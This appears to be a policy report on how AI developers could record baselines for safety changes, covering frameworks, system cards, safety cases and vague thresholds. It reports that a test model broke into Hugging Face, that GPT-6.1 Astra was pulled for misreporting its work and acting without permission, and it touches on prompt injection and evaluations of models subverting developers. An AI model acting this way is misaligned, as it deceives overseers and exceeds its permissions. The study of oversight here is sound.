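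On 18 August OpenAI said it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, the company thought the document, most of which dates from December 2023, no longer fitted the systems it was building. OpenAI also described a new monitoring system that examines every token (roughly, every piece of a word) a model produces and is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity. The system adds about 20 per cent to the computing cost. OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face because it had underestimated what the model could do.

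A developer that rewrites its thresholds just as a model is crossing them could be moving the limit to suit the model, as in the earlier example of the laboratory threshold. OpenAI avoided this problem, at least when it classified Astra. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced on 1 September that Astra met the Critical threshold under the existing Preparedness Framework and needed stronger safeguards. Readers could compare that decision with a text OpenAI had published more than a year before, but if the new version had come first, "Critical" might have meant something else.

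OpenAI seems not to have published the new version by December 2026, although its practice has continued to change. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a post from 18 November, describes several measures that it adopted after the Hugging Face incident:

- It trains frontier models without live internet access.
- It monitors every internal deployment in which a model can use tools.
- It requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and from internal use to release.
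- It has begun to write safety cases.

These measures probably make OpenAI's models safer, but they also leave the Preparedness Framework out of date. If OpenAI later gave models internet access during training again, that would be a clear retreat from its practice in November 2026. But a reviewer who used version 2 of the framework as the baseline might conclude that nothing had changed, because that version predates the restriction. The same problem arose when licensees improved their plants without updating their FSARs.

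### Which version is current?

The table gives the latest known version of each document as of December 2026.

| Document | Latest known version |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | Version 3.4, effective 8 July 2026 |
| Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework | Published shortly before 1 January 2026 |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Version 2, last updated 15 April 2025; OpenAI announced a rewrite in August 2026 |
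| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework | Published 28 May 2026 |

The voluntary documents are easier to identify by version. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a version number, an effective date and a log of changes going back to 2023. Anthropic's website also lists earlier versions, with redlines that show what it added and deleted. Readers need these because the policy went from version 3.0 to 3.4 between February and July 2026. The August risk report lists new thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons among the changes since the previous report, so someone with an old copy of the policy could apply a threshold that Anthropic has since replaced.

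The text of OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework has no version number or date, though OpenAI promises a changelog for material updates. ConductAtlas (2026), an outside service that monitors companies' policies, stores a digital fingerprint of each version of the web page that announces the framework. The fingerprint changed on 10 September 2026, but OpenAI had only removed a loading indicator and reformatted the title. The framework itself could change without the page changing, so the service could miss a revision.

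### Is the text specific, and does the company follow it?

Voluntary frameworks also tend to be more specific than compliance documents, as the pairs from Anthropic and OpenAI show. A framework written for the EU could be more specific still. In METR's template, a model reaches one tier when it succeeds half the time at hacking problems that take a typical human expert eight hours. Before developing such a model, the company must be able to stop most malicious attackers from stealing its weights. Before releasing it, the company must verify the identity of customers who want to use its advanced hacking abilities. But METR points out that the Code doesn't prescribe these tiers or safeguards, so a company may choose vaguer ones, and the public might never see them.

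Companies don't always follow their voluntary frameworks, however specific they are. In August 2025 xAI published a framework that barred it from deploying a model that lied more than half the time on the MASK honesty test. According to Gallagher, one week later it released a model that lied 71.9 per cent of the time. xAI answered that the limit didn't apply, because the model was for writing code. The exact limit made the conflict easy to see, much as the 250-hour wait did at Millstone, but because the framework was voluntary, nobody had the authority to decide whether xAI's exception was legitimate.

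At other times outsiders can't tell whether practice matches the text. Google commits to re-evaluate a model when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". In February 2026 it released an updated reasoning mode that scored 84.6 per cent on a test of abstract puzzles, compared with 31.1 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro. When the Midas Project asked about new risk evaluations, a spokesperson first said that the earlier model's evaluations applied, and later added that Google had run further evaluations and found the update safe. Gallagher also disputes OpenAI's treatment of its GPT-5.3-Codex model, in a disagreement about the wording of OpenAI's framework.

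A framework can also become inaccurate when a company reorganizes. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, but OpenAI replied that the team remained. If the newspaper was right, OpenAI may have changed or eliminated the role of head of preparedness, which has a part in its procedure for updating its compliance framework. Under SB 53, companies can face penalties for false statements about how they implement their frameworks, so the law gives them more reason to keep the compliance framework accurate than the voluntary one.

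### Has anyone outside the company accepted it?

All the candidates fail the last test. The companies write their own frameworks and decide when to change them, and no authority has to agree that the rules are strict enough. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group that has long campaigned on AI risk, concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development at specified danger thresholds. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reports that the reviewers called this "moving the goalposts". They could make the charge because the earlier commitments were public, but they could not stop the changes.

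The penalty in SB 53 is also small for companies of this size. Gallagher calculates that the maximum of $1 million is about 0.00014 per cent of OpenAI's valuation at the time, $730 billion. The harm to a company's reputation from a lawsuit might matter more than the fine, and penalties for repeated violations would add up. Still, a company that found its framework inconvenient would have little reason to violate it, because it could lawfully change the framework and publish its reasons within 30 days.

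The compliance document is probably the best of the three candidates for judging changes to a developer's rules, because the company must follow it and disclose material modifications. A reviewer would also need a fixed version of the voluntary framework, since the compliance document omits most of the specific commitments. The AI Office could in principle do more, because it can obtain the fullest text and could state whether it finds that text adequate. Even then, it would be accepting a way of making decisions rather than confirming that a particular system is safe.

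## Which record could be the baseline for a model and its safeguards?

A reviewer judging a change to an AI system needs a record of the system before the change. The record should identify the model version, its safeguards, the tools it can use and who can use it, and include the test results that show how dangerous the model is. Developers already write several documents that contain some of this. Most publish a system card when they release a model. Those that sign the EU's Code of Practice also send a model report to the AI Office. Some developers have begun to write safety cases.

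### System cards and risk reports

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports a software-writing model's results on tests of biology and hacking, and describes the safeguards that apply by default. For example, the model works in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, with network access turned off. OpenAI explains that this reduces the risk of data theft and of prompt injection, in which hidden instructions in a web page or file take control of the model. If OpenAI later turned network access on by default, a reviewer could use the card to identify the change and the risks to investigate.

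Users of the cloud version can give each project access to particular websites or the whole internet. The card therefore records a default and a range of permitted settings, much as a drug application records a range of drying temperatures. It can't show how any one customer has set up the model.

Test scores are harder to use as a baseline because the tests change. OpenAI replaced its older tests for disallowed content after its models came close to the maximum score. It reworked its set of hacking challenges in July 2025 and added scenarios to its simulated computer network in three later system cards. A rise from 75 per cent in one card to 80 per cent in the next may reflect an easier test rather than greater hacking ability.

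Even on an unchanged test, two scores may not be comparable. On one set of biology questions, GPT-5.2-Thinking refused or gave only a safe partial answer 30 per cent of the time, while GPT-5.2-Codex did so 0.1 per cent of the time. OpenAI says these responses explain an apparent dip in GPT-5.2-Thinking's performance. If a model knows the answers to 70 per cent of the questions but refuses 30 per cent at random, it scores 49 per cent when refusals count as wrong and 79 per cent when they count as correct. A model with the same knowledge that never refuses scores 70 per cent. OpenAI counts refusals as successes when it decides whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, so that it doesn't underestimate what a cautious model can do. A reviewer has to know how the recorded score counts refusals.

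Reactor engineers solved the same problem by using the same method to analyze the plant before and after a change. An AI developer can do this by running the old model on the new tests, as OpenAI did when it compared GPT-5.3-Codex with GPT-5.2-Thinking on its latest tests of disallowed content. The developer has to keep the old model in working order to do this.

A model's classification is also a coarse baseline. GPT-5.3-Codex passed the thresholds on all three of OpenAI's hacking tests, but OpenAI considers passing them necessary but not sufficient for a High rating. It treated the model as High because it couldn't rule out that the model had reached that level. A later model could be much better at hacking and still have the same rating, so a reviewer who compared only the ratings would see no change.

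System cards mostly report results at the time of release. They don't cover later changes unless the developer issues an update, and a list of results doesn't show which ones the release decision depended on. OpenAI also writes separate reports on a model's capabilities and its safeguards. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, an internal committee called the Safety Advisory Group reviews both, assesses the remaining risk and makes a recommendation to the company's leadership. Separate reports would help a reviewer tell whether a model had become more capable or its safeguards had become weaker. Anthropic's risk reports fill a different gap by also covering how the company's own staff use its models.

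### Model reports under the EU Code

The EU's model reports come closer to a safety analysis. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires a developer to complete a full risk assessment before it puts a model on the EU market. The developer identifies the model's systemic risks (those that could cause large-scale harm), analyzes each one and decides whether the risks are acceptable. If they aren't, it adds safeguards and repeats the assessment. It then reports to the AI Office on what it did.

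For each risk, the developer must write scenarios of how harm could occur. These could serve the same purpose as the accidents "previously evaluated" in a reactor's FSAR. A reviewer could ask whether a change makes one of the scenarios more likely or creates one that the developer hasn't considered. Under the Code, developers can choose the number of scenarios and their level of detail, as long as they are "appropriate", so some developers may give reviewers much less to compare a change against than others.

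A model report also covers how the developer wants the model to behave. GovAI's *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* explains that this description should include the model's principles, how it ranks them, and the topics it should refuse to discuss, wherever these could significantly affect systemic risk. If a developer dropped a class of pathogens from the refusal topics, a reviewer could find the deletion by comparing two versions of the description. GovAI suggests checking for omissions by comparing the description with the developer's advertising, its framework and the tests in the report.

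A developer must update the report when the reasons for accepting the model's risks no longer hold. In its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI states the trigger as reasonable grounds to believe that the basis for accepting the risks "has been materially undermined". It gives three examples:

- Further training materially changes what the model can do.
- OpenAI uses the model in new ways, or connects it to its other systems, and this materially increases the risk.
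- A serious incident occurs.

This trigger also covers changes outside the model. If OpenAI connected an unchanged model to laboratory robots, for example, it might have to update the report. But the trigger's usefulness depends on how well the company recorded why it accepted the risk. OpenAI says it documents a justification for each model, including the "reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the justification may no longer hold". A justification might state, for example, that the risk is acceptable as long as the model can't order materials from a supplier. An engineer who later gave the model a purchasing tool could see at once that the justification no longer held.

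OpenAI also decides every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models. It makes an exception if the model's capabilities haven't materially changed since the last update, if it plans to release a more capable model within a month, or if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" than another. The exception for an upcoming release means OpenAI doesn't have to write two reports in quick succession, but it doesn't require OpenAI to withdraw the older model, and customers may use that model for months afterwards.

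Outsiders may see little of these reports. According to *Overview of the Code of Practice*, signatories must keep detailed safety records for at least ten years but publish only summaries, and only where publication helps reduce risk. The AI Office is therefore much better placed than the public to compare an old report with a new one.

### Similarly safe models

The Code also lets a developer rely on an earlier assessment of a different model, which the Code calls a safe reference model. Makers of generic drugs do something similar when they compare their labeling with the original drug's. *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, an encyclopedia article, describes the conditions, which a developer could work through in this order:

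1. Choose a reference model that the provider has already shown to comply with the Code.
2. Obtain enough information about the reference model to make a comparison. Usually only the company that built the model has this information.
3. Run both models on benchmarks and check that their performance is comparable.
4. Compare other characteristics, such as the models' architecture (the internal design), and check that they are similar.

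A developer that meets these conditions doesn't need to have independent outside evaluators test the new model or to publish the summary. OpenAI also uses the same status as a reason not to update a model report.

Suppose a developer has fully assessed model A and then trains a smaller, cheaper model B in the same way. If B does no better than A on tests of hacking and biology, outside evaluators would probably learn little by repeating all their work. If the developer also gives B access to customers' bank accounts, the two models' test scores may still match, but A's assessment would not have covered the risk of a model stealing money. The developer would have to look for new scenarios as well as compare scores.

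Capability benchmarks can also miss when a model's behavior gets worse. In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after comparing it with its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. According to thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, OpenAI's head of safety systems told the Wall Street Journal that the new model was more deceptive about what it had and hadn't done and would push ahead with tasks without asking for permission. A developer that compared only the two models' capabilities might have called them similarly safe.

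The safe reference model is probably the AI arrangement most like 50.59, because it spares the developer some outside scrutiny if a new model is close enough to an old one. But a reactor licensee starts from an analysis that the NRC reviewed before licensing the plant. Under the Code, the developer itself decides that the reference model's risks are acceptable and reports this to the AI Office. If that first judgment was wrong, the mistake may carry over to every model the developer compares with the reference.

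### Safety cases

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a particular context. Companies in other safety-critical industries have long written safety cases, and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that AI developers use them to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. That paper counts applying safeguards as part of development, so a safety case can cover a model's filters as well as the model.

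A safety case states which evidence supports which claim. The table sets out a much simplified example, in which a company argues that its chatbot won't help attackers build a weapon.

| Line | Claim | Support |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A filter blocks 99.9 per cent of dangerous requests | A test of version 4 of the filter |
| 2 | The company suspends an account after 10 blocked requests | The settings of the monitoring system |
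| 3 | Nobody outside the company can use the model without the filter | A security audit |
| 4 | An attacker has about a 1 per cent chance of getting a dangerous answer | Lines 1, 2 and 3 |

The figure in line 4 follows from the others. If the filter has an independent 99.9 per cent chance of blocking each request, its chance of blocking 10 in a row is 0.999 to the power of 10, or about 99 per cent, so the attacker succeeds about 1 per cent of the time.

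Now the company wants to install version 5 of the filter, which is faster but blocks only 99.5 per cent of dangerous requests. The reviewer can see that this affects line 1 and therefore line 4, where the attacker's chance rises to about 5 per cent. She doesn't need to repeat the security audit. If the company instead keeps the old filter but suspends accounts only after 100 blocked requests, the change affects line 2, and the attacker's chance rises to about 10 per cent. If the company publishes the model's weights, line 3 is no longer true, and lines 1 and 2 offer no protection because anyone could run the model without the filter.

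A system card could contain the same test results without showing these connections. In a safety case, the reviewer can use the connections to see which parts of the old analysis still apply, much as the engineer used the heat calculation to check whether a weaker pump was adequate.

But the reviewer can only trace a change through the written claims. The case in the table assumes that an attacker has one account. With 100 accounts, the attacker can make 1,000 attempts and has about a 63 per cent chance of success. Opening 100 accounts would be easier if the company stopped checking customers' identities, but identity checks don't appear in the table. A reviewer might therefore conclude that the change didn't affect the safety case.

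A dynamic safety case is one that its authors keep updating while people use the system. The company could repeat its filter test every week and reopen line 1 whenever the result fell below 99.9 per cent. This would help with a problem the NRC found at Millstone, where the written analysis no longer matched what the plant did. But if the company replaced 99.9 with the latest result each week, the filter could gradually get worse and still match the document. The company would have to keep the accepted figure alongside the current one so a reviewer could compare them.

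### The last assessed model

A developer needs a rule for when an old assessment no longer covers the current model, whichever record it uses as the baseline. One approach is to require new tests once a model is materially more capable than the last one the developer tested. The comparison must be with the last model assessed rather than the last one released, because otherwise a series of small improvements can add up to a large one without triggering new tests.

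Suppose a developer requires a new assessment when a model's score on a hacking test rises by 10 points. It assesses model A and then releases three successors.

| Model | Score | Rise over the previous release | Rise over the last assessed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | Already assessed | Already assessed |
| B | 46 | 6 | 6 |
| C | 52 | 6 | 12, so the developer assesses C |
| D | 58 | 6 | 6 |

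If the developer compared each model with the previous release, it would never carry out another assessment, even though the score rose by 18 points.

Developers have used different triggers for testing. OpenAI's first framework called for tests at least every time effective training compute doubled, according to *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, a forum post from when the framework appeared. Effective compute is the amount of computing used in training, adjusted for improvements in algorithms. A doubling is fairly easy to check, but a developer can also make a system more capable without more training, by giving the model new tools or more time to think.

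In its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI mentions two possible triggers for lighter tests: releasing an updated model, and having reason to believe that a model's risks may have materially changed. Either would cover new tools or longer thinking. But OpenAI says only that it "may from time to time" run these tests, so neither trigger obliges it to run them.

Google DeepMind commits to re-evaluating a model after a material increase in performance from any source, but it doesn't specify how large the increase has to be. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy provides for regular risk reports, which give reviewers a fairly recent reference without anyone having to decide that a change is material. However, a model can change a great deal between two reports.

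Samwald and colleagues let developers set trigger points for lighter tests based on time, training compute, stage of development, user access, the compute a model uses to answer, or affordances (what its tools and surroundings let it do). A developer could combine these, for instance by testing a model every three months and whenever it gets a new tool.

Where the trigger depends on the word "material", the company that wants to release the model also decides whether the trigger applies. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, has said the policy created "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked dangerous capabilities. Gallagher notes that he doesn't believe Anthropic made unreasonable decisions as a result. A numerical trigger would be less open to such pressure.

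### The dispute over Gemini 3 Deep Think

Google's trigger was at issue in the dispute over Deep Think, Gemini 3's reasoning mode. Google updated Deep Think on 12 February 2026, and the new version scored 53.5 points higher than Gemini 3 Pro on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract puzzles.

Google first told the Midas Project that the existing evaluations applied, on the grounds that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro. It mentioned further evaluations only in its second reply. A week after releasing the updated Deep Think, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had already been running on Gemini 3.1 Pro. If so, people used an unannounced frontier model for seven days while Google pointed to the evaluation of its predecessor.

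The timing makes Gallagher's claim plausible but doesn't prove it. If Gallagher is right, Google's first reply used the wrong baseline. If Deep Think did run on Gemini 3 Pro, the reply was accurate about the model but incomplete, because a reasoning mode changes what the same model can do and Google's own trigger refers to performance. Such a large rise is hard to dismiss as immaterial, even though part of it may come from comparing a special reasoning mode with the ordinary model.

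The scores don't show that Deep Think was dangerous, because a model can become much better at abstract puzzles without improving as much at designing weapons. Google's further evaluations may have settled whether it was dangerous, but outsiders don't know what they covered, whether Google compared the results with Gemini 3 Pro's, or which model Deep Think was using. A published record of the exact model version, its reasoning settings and the date of each evaluation would have resolved most of the dispute.

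### OpenAI's safety cases for training

A model can also cause harm before its developer releases it, as OpenAI found when models it was testing broke into Hugging Face. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to write structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from scores on its work. OpenAI wants this documentation to eventually become a full safety case. But it calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts they can yet be as rigorous for AI as they are for aviation or nuclear power, because models behave in complex new ways at each level of capability.

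Change control is hard to apply to a training run because the model changes continuously, and nobody could approve each new set of weights. But the developer can fix other things, such as the training tasks, the sandbox that contains the model, and the rules for stopping the run. OpenAI's guidelines cover all of these. For example, a run should pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority safety alert about it within a set time, according to *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a report by the Chinese technology news site IT之家. This rule resembles an operating limit in a reactor's technical specifications. If OpenAI doubled the time allowed, a reviewer could identify the change without knowing anything about the weights.

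The guidelines also ask developers to keep track of where they use a model's output. A developer may use one model to write training data for another model or to grade that model's work. If the first model turns out to be misaligned, meaning it pursues goals its developer didn't intend, engineers need to find every later model it influenced. Configuration managers keep similar records so they can trace a faulty batch of parts.

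In November, OpenAI described the safety reviews it conducts before using a model internally and again before releasing it. It evaluates whether the protections at each stage are together sufficient for what the model can do and access. During research, OpenAI relies heavily on sandboxes and monitoring. As the model gains broader access during deployment, the company relies more on the model's own good behavior and on controls in the surrounding system.

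A safety case for one stage can't simply carry over to the next. The claim that a model can't send data to the internet may be true in a research sandbox but false on an employee's computer. The reviewer has to find each claim that depended on the sandbox and ask what supports it now.

### Who accepts the record?

Under OpenAI's guidelines, several senior managers review the safety case for a training run, and each can veto the run. IT之家 lists the head or vice president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist. The managers in charge of a run are responsible for its safety case, and OpenAI wants their performance reviews to reflect this. That gives them a reason to take the safety case seriously, though they still have a strong interest in continuing the run. thezvi would extend the veto to the board and technical staff, so that it doesn't rest with one level of management.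 He also doubts that OpenAI's full list of measures would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced model, and worries about relying on a list of known risks.

The stage reviews have a looser rule. OpenAI says the Safety Advisory Group "may" review the decisions and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. Under the Preparedness Framework, the group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership can accept or reject its advice, and the board committee oversees the decisions.

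Other developers also kept these decisions largely inside the company, at least in 2025. *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a comparison from that year, reports that councils within Google reviewed and approved the response when a model reached an alert threshold. Anthropic referred high-risk cases to its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the board's members.

Outside experts have begun to check some of OpenAI's claims. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced on 16 November that four organizations would work inside the company. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, is sending six people for four months to assess four claims, as described by thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds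 Good Evaluators*:

- Training did not reward models for subverting their developers' intentions.
- Demanding tests do not bring out such behavior.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.

These claims are specific enough to form part of a safety case. If Apollo confirmed that OpenAI could detect the reasoning, a reviewer would know to question that finding after a later change to the monitoring system. Apollo will publish its conclusions, and OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information but not findings that are merely unfavorable. Publishing an assessment is not the same as accepting a safety case, because Apollo cannot use its conclusions to stop a model's training or release.

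The US government has sometimes had that power in practice. Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, an opinion piece from June 2026, argued that an executive order on AI and cybersecurity, nominally about voluntary testing, had made government approval mandatory. The administration had withdrawn public access to Anthropic's Fable model, and it appeared to have asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of US companies. According to the piece, nobody, including the administration, knew what a developer had to show to get approval. Such permission can delay a dangerous release, but it doesn't create a baseline. If a company got permission to release a model and later gave it new tools, neither the company nor the government could tell whether the permission still applied.

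## How vague are the frameworks' thresholds and commitments?

AI developers' frameworks are mostly vague about how much risk a company will accept, but clearer about who decides. The main evidence comes from SaferAI, which rates AI developers' risk management. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria.

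### The SaferAI study

The researchers adapted their criteria from risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. For each criterion, they wrote a checklist of what a framework should contain. A framework scores 0 per cent on a criterion it doesn't mention and 100 per cent on one it covers to the highest standard, with steps at 10, 25, 50, 75 and 90. A company that writes "we may consider" a measure scores lower than one that writes "we will". One researcher scored three of the study's four parts, another scored the fourth, and two more checked all the scores for consistency.

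The overall score is a weighted average. In the latest version of the study, scores range from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with OpenAI at 33 and a median of 18. The first version, from December 2025, had slightly different figures, including a top score of 35.

Stelling and colleagues also calculated what a company would score if it copied the best framework on every criterion. If one company scores 90 and 10 on two equally weighted criteria, and another scores 10 and 90, each averages 50, but a company that copied the better framework on each criterion would score 90. Across all 65 criteria, this combined score is 54 per cent, three times the median.

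| Part of the study (a quarter of the score each) | Median | Highest company | Best of all peers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | OpenAI, 32% | 47% |
| Analyzing risks and setting limits | 17% | OpenAI, 28% | 39% |
| Safeguards and monitoring | 21% | Anthropic, 41% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | Anthropic, 49% | 75% |

Most companies could greatly improve their governance by copying one another. Copying would help less with risk limits, because no company has written good limits. The researchers suggest that other industries have long used boards and auditors, while methods for setting and measuring acceptable AI risk may not exist yet.

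Scores for risk tolerance, the maximum risk a company is willing to accept, are among the lowest. Meta scored highest, with 22 per cent. A full definition of risk tolerance would give both the severity of a harm and its probability. OpenAI defines severe harm by the number of casualties or the cost of the damage, but doesn't specify how likely such harm may be before the risk becomes unacceptable. A company that tolerated a 1 in 100 chance each year and one that tolerated 1 in a million could both adopt OpenAI's definition.

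Capability thresholds are rarely numerical either. Eight of the twelve companies scored 10 per cent or less for numerical thresholds. One exception is OpenAI's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. A model crosses that threshold if it helps produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and keeps this up for several months.

Ten of the twelve companies scored at least 50 per cent for explaining how they decide whether to go ahead with a model. So a reader can often find out how a company would decide whether to release a dangerous model, but not how much danger would make it refuse.

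### What the scores don't measure

The overall score measures vagueness only indirectly. Companies also lose points for having no internal auditor or no process for finding unknown risks, so a short, precise framework could score badly. A precise threshold that is far too high can still score well, because the researchers checked whether a commitment was present without judging whether it was wise.

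The scores cover companies' written frameworks rather than their practice, so a company with careful staff and a thin framework scores lower than one with a detailed framework that it ignores. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI released its Grok 4 model without a model card (xAI's name for a system card), although it had committed to sharing evaluation results.

Scoring also involves judgment, and small differences mean little. Meta scored 21 per cent and Google DeepMind 20, but two other assessments that considered more than frameworks put Google DeepMind ahead. The researchers disclose that SaferAI helped write G42's framework, which came third, and they describe their criteria as aspirational. Nobody has scored a reactor's safety analysis report in the same way, so the study doesn't establish how far AI developers are behind the nuclear industry.

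At least one finding looks wrong or depends on a narrow definition. The researchers report that no company set a measurable standard for its safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for users who try to get around them. But the framework they scored for xAI (2025) required models to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry before deployment. The researchers may have counted this limit under another criterion.

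Several frameworks have also changed since the study. The researchers scored version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from May 2025, which is now at version 3.4. They scored version 3.0 of Google's framework, which Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) announced on a page that Google updated in April 2026. OpenAI's score is probably the most current, because they scored the April 2025 version, which is still the latest known.

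xAI has replaced its framework twice, and some of the study's main examples no longer match the text. The researchers praised xAI for publishing the steps by which someone might use AI to build a biological or chemical weapon, which they called the best practice in the industry. They also credited it with a numerical definition of catastrophic misuse, more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Neither appears in the framework that xAI (2026) put into effect on 30 June. The new text is more specific about security, however. xAI scored 0 in the study for its security measures because it claimed only to have "appropriate" standards, but it now names the published standard it follows.

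### Four kinds of vague wording

Vague wording can leave different parts of a rule undefined. Suppose a company starts with a clear rule: if a model lets novices complete 40 per cent of the steps in a laboratory task, the company will install a filter that blocks 99 per cent of dangerous requests. The table shows four ways to weaken this rule.

| Kind of wording | The weakened rule | What a reader can't tell |
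|---|---|---|
| Undefined degree | If a model gives novices meaningful help, the company will install the filter | Whether a model that reaches 45 per cent is covered |
| Discretion over action | If a model reaches 40 per cent, the company may install the filter | Whether the company will do anything |
| Safeguards specified later | If a model reaches 40 per cent, the company will develop suitable safeguards | What the company will install |
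| Relative to competitors | If a model reaches 40 per cent, the company will install the filter unless a competitor has released a similar model without one | Whether the rule applies today |

Thresholds often use words of degree without defining them. Google DeepMind wrote that its thresholds correspond to a "heightened risk of severe harm", but according to Stelling and colleagues it didn't define those terms. Two careful readers could disagree about whether a model had crossed such a threshold, and they couldn't use the framework to settle the disagreement.

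A discretionary commitment leaves the company free not to act even when everyone agrees that the condition holds. Many companies use phrases such as "may consider" in their commitments to pause development. xAI's August 2025 framework and its current one both contain a discretionary clause. If xAI determines that running a system would "materially and unjustifiably" increase a risk, it "may temporarily fully shut down" that system. The clause's degree words are also undefined, so xAI could leave the system running either because it judged the increase justifiable or because it chose not to act.

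A commitment worded with "will" instead of "may" can still be vague. In its current framework, xAI promises that it "will only proceed" with a model whose risks it has determined to be acceptable, but it publishes no test for what is acceptable.

Companies also leave safeguards to be specified later. Google DeepMind described an "iterative and flexible tailoring of mitigations" to the risks it encounters. Companies tend to give less detail about safeguards for the most dangerous levels. Anthropic gave detailed safeguards for its lower level of protection but mostly general aims for the next one. OpenAI described its security measures for High models but not for Critical ones, and G42 described safeguards for the first three of its four levels.

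A reader can't judge whether a company is ready for a dangerous model if the company has promised only to work out the safeguards when it needs them. There is still a reasonable case for waiting, because nobody may know yet how to control a model that doesn't exist, and a company that commits to one method too early might have to use it after finding a better one. Companies are more specific about protecting model weights than about preventing misuse, probably because they can borrow from ordinary computer security. Amazon, for example, names the encryption standards it uses.

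### Thresholds relative to competitors

*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a brief for the research group GovAI (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), reports that at least six companies consider their competitors' models when they assess the risk of their own. It identifies explicit or implicit references to this practice in the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon.

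OpenAI has one of the most detailed clauses on responding to other developers. If another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may reduce the safeguards it requires for its own models. It must first determine that this wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and it must publicly acknowledge the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Meta's threshold itself depends on what other models can do, because a model crosses it only if it would "uniquely enable" a disaster. If a competitor releases an equally capable model, Meta's model may no longer meet the threshold.

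Such a clause makes the baseline change even though the text stays the same. In the earlier example, the replacement pump had to deliver at least 91 litres a second because of the plant's heat load. Suppose the rule instead required a pump no weaker than the weakest one at any other plant. The engineer could then install a pump that delivers 85 litres a second as soon as another plant did, even though her own plant would produce as much heat as before.

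Suppose an AI developer's filter blocks 99 per cent of dangerous requests, and a competitor releases a similar model whose filter blocks 90 per cent. The developer could lower its own figure to 91 per cent and still be more protective than the competitor, but its model would then answer nine times as many dangerous requests as before. If the competitor later fell to 80 per cent, the developer could consider 81, and a reviewer comparing versions of the framework would find no change.

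Companies can measure relative risk without a moving baseline. When Anthropic first assessed a model's risk, before considering safeguards, it compared the model against the world of 2023, according to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. The comparison would be the same in 2025 or 2026. European transport regulators also use a relative rule: a new system must not be more dangerous than the existing state of the art. Standards under that rule can rise as technology improves, but a reckless competitor can't lower them.

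To use a competitor's model as the baseline properly, a company would have to establish three things:

1. The competitor's model has crossed the capability threshold. Companies find this hard to determine even for their own models. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards while it was still working out whether the model needed them.
2. The competitor's safeguards are weaker. Companies may keep some safeguards secret, and outsiders can't always detect them by using the model.
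3. Lowering its own safeguards wouldn't meaningfully increase the total risk. This is false for harms that grow with the number of users, such as bad medical advice. It can also be false if attackers combine two models with different strengths.

Williams and colleagues warn that errors in the first two steps could lead a company to wrongly lower its safeguards. Standards could also erode without any errors. One careless release might lead several companies to relax their standards at once, or many increases in risk, each too small to seem important, might accumulate. Ten releases that each raise the total risk by 2 per cent would together raise it by about 22 per cent.

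The Frontier Model Forum calls this gradual increase "risk creep", but it also gives reasons against fixed thresholds. A developer that keeps to a fixed standard could lose customers to companies with weaker safeguards, leaving the world no safer and the careful developer with less influence. Threats can also change for reasons unrelated to AI, so a threshold set in 2023 might become too strict or too lenient. The Forum leaves the choice open and suggests that companies might need common standards. Its members are the same six companies that Williams and colleagues identified, so they have an interest in keeping the flexible option.

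The argument is strongest against a fixed standard that only one company follows, and weaker as a reason to let a company change its safeguards without recording the change. If OpenAI kept its promise to acknowledge an adjustment, reviewers would at least have a date and a reason.

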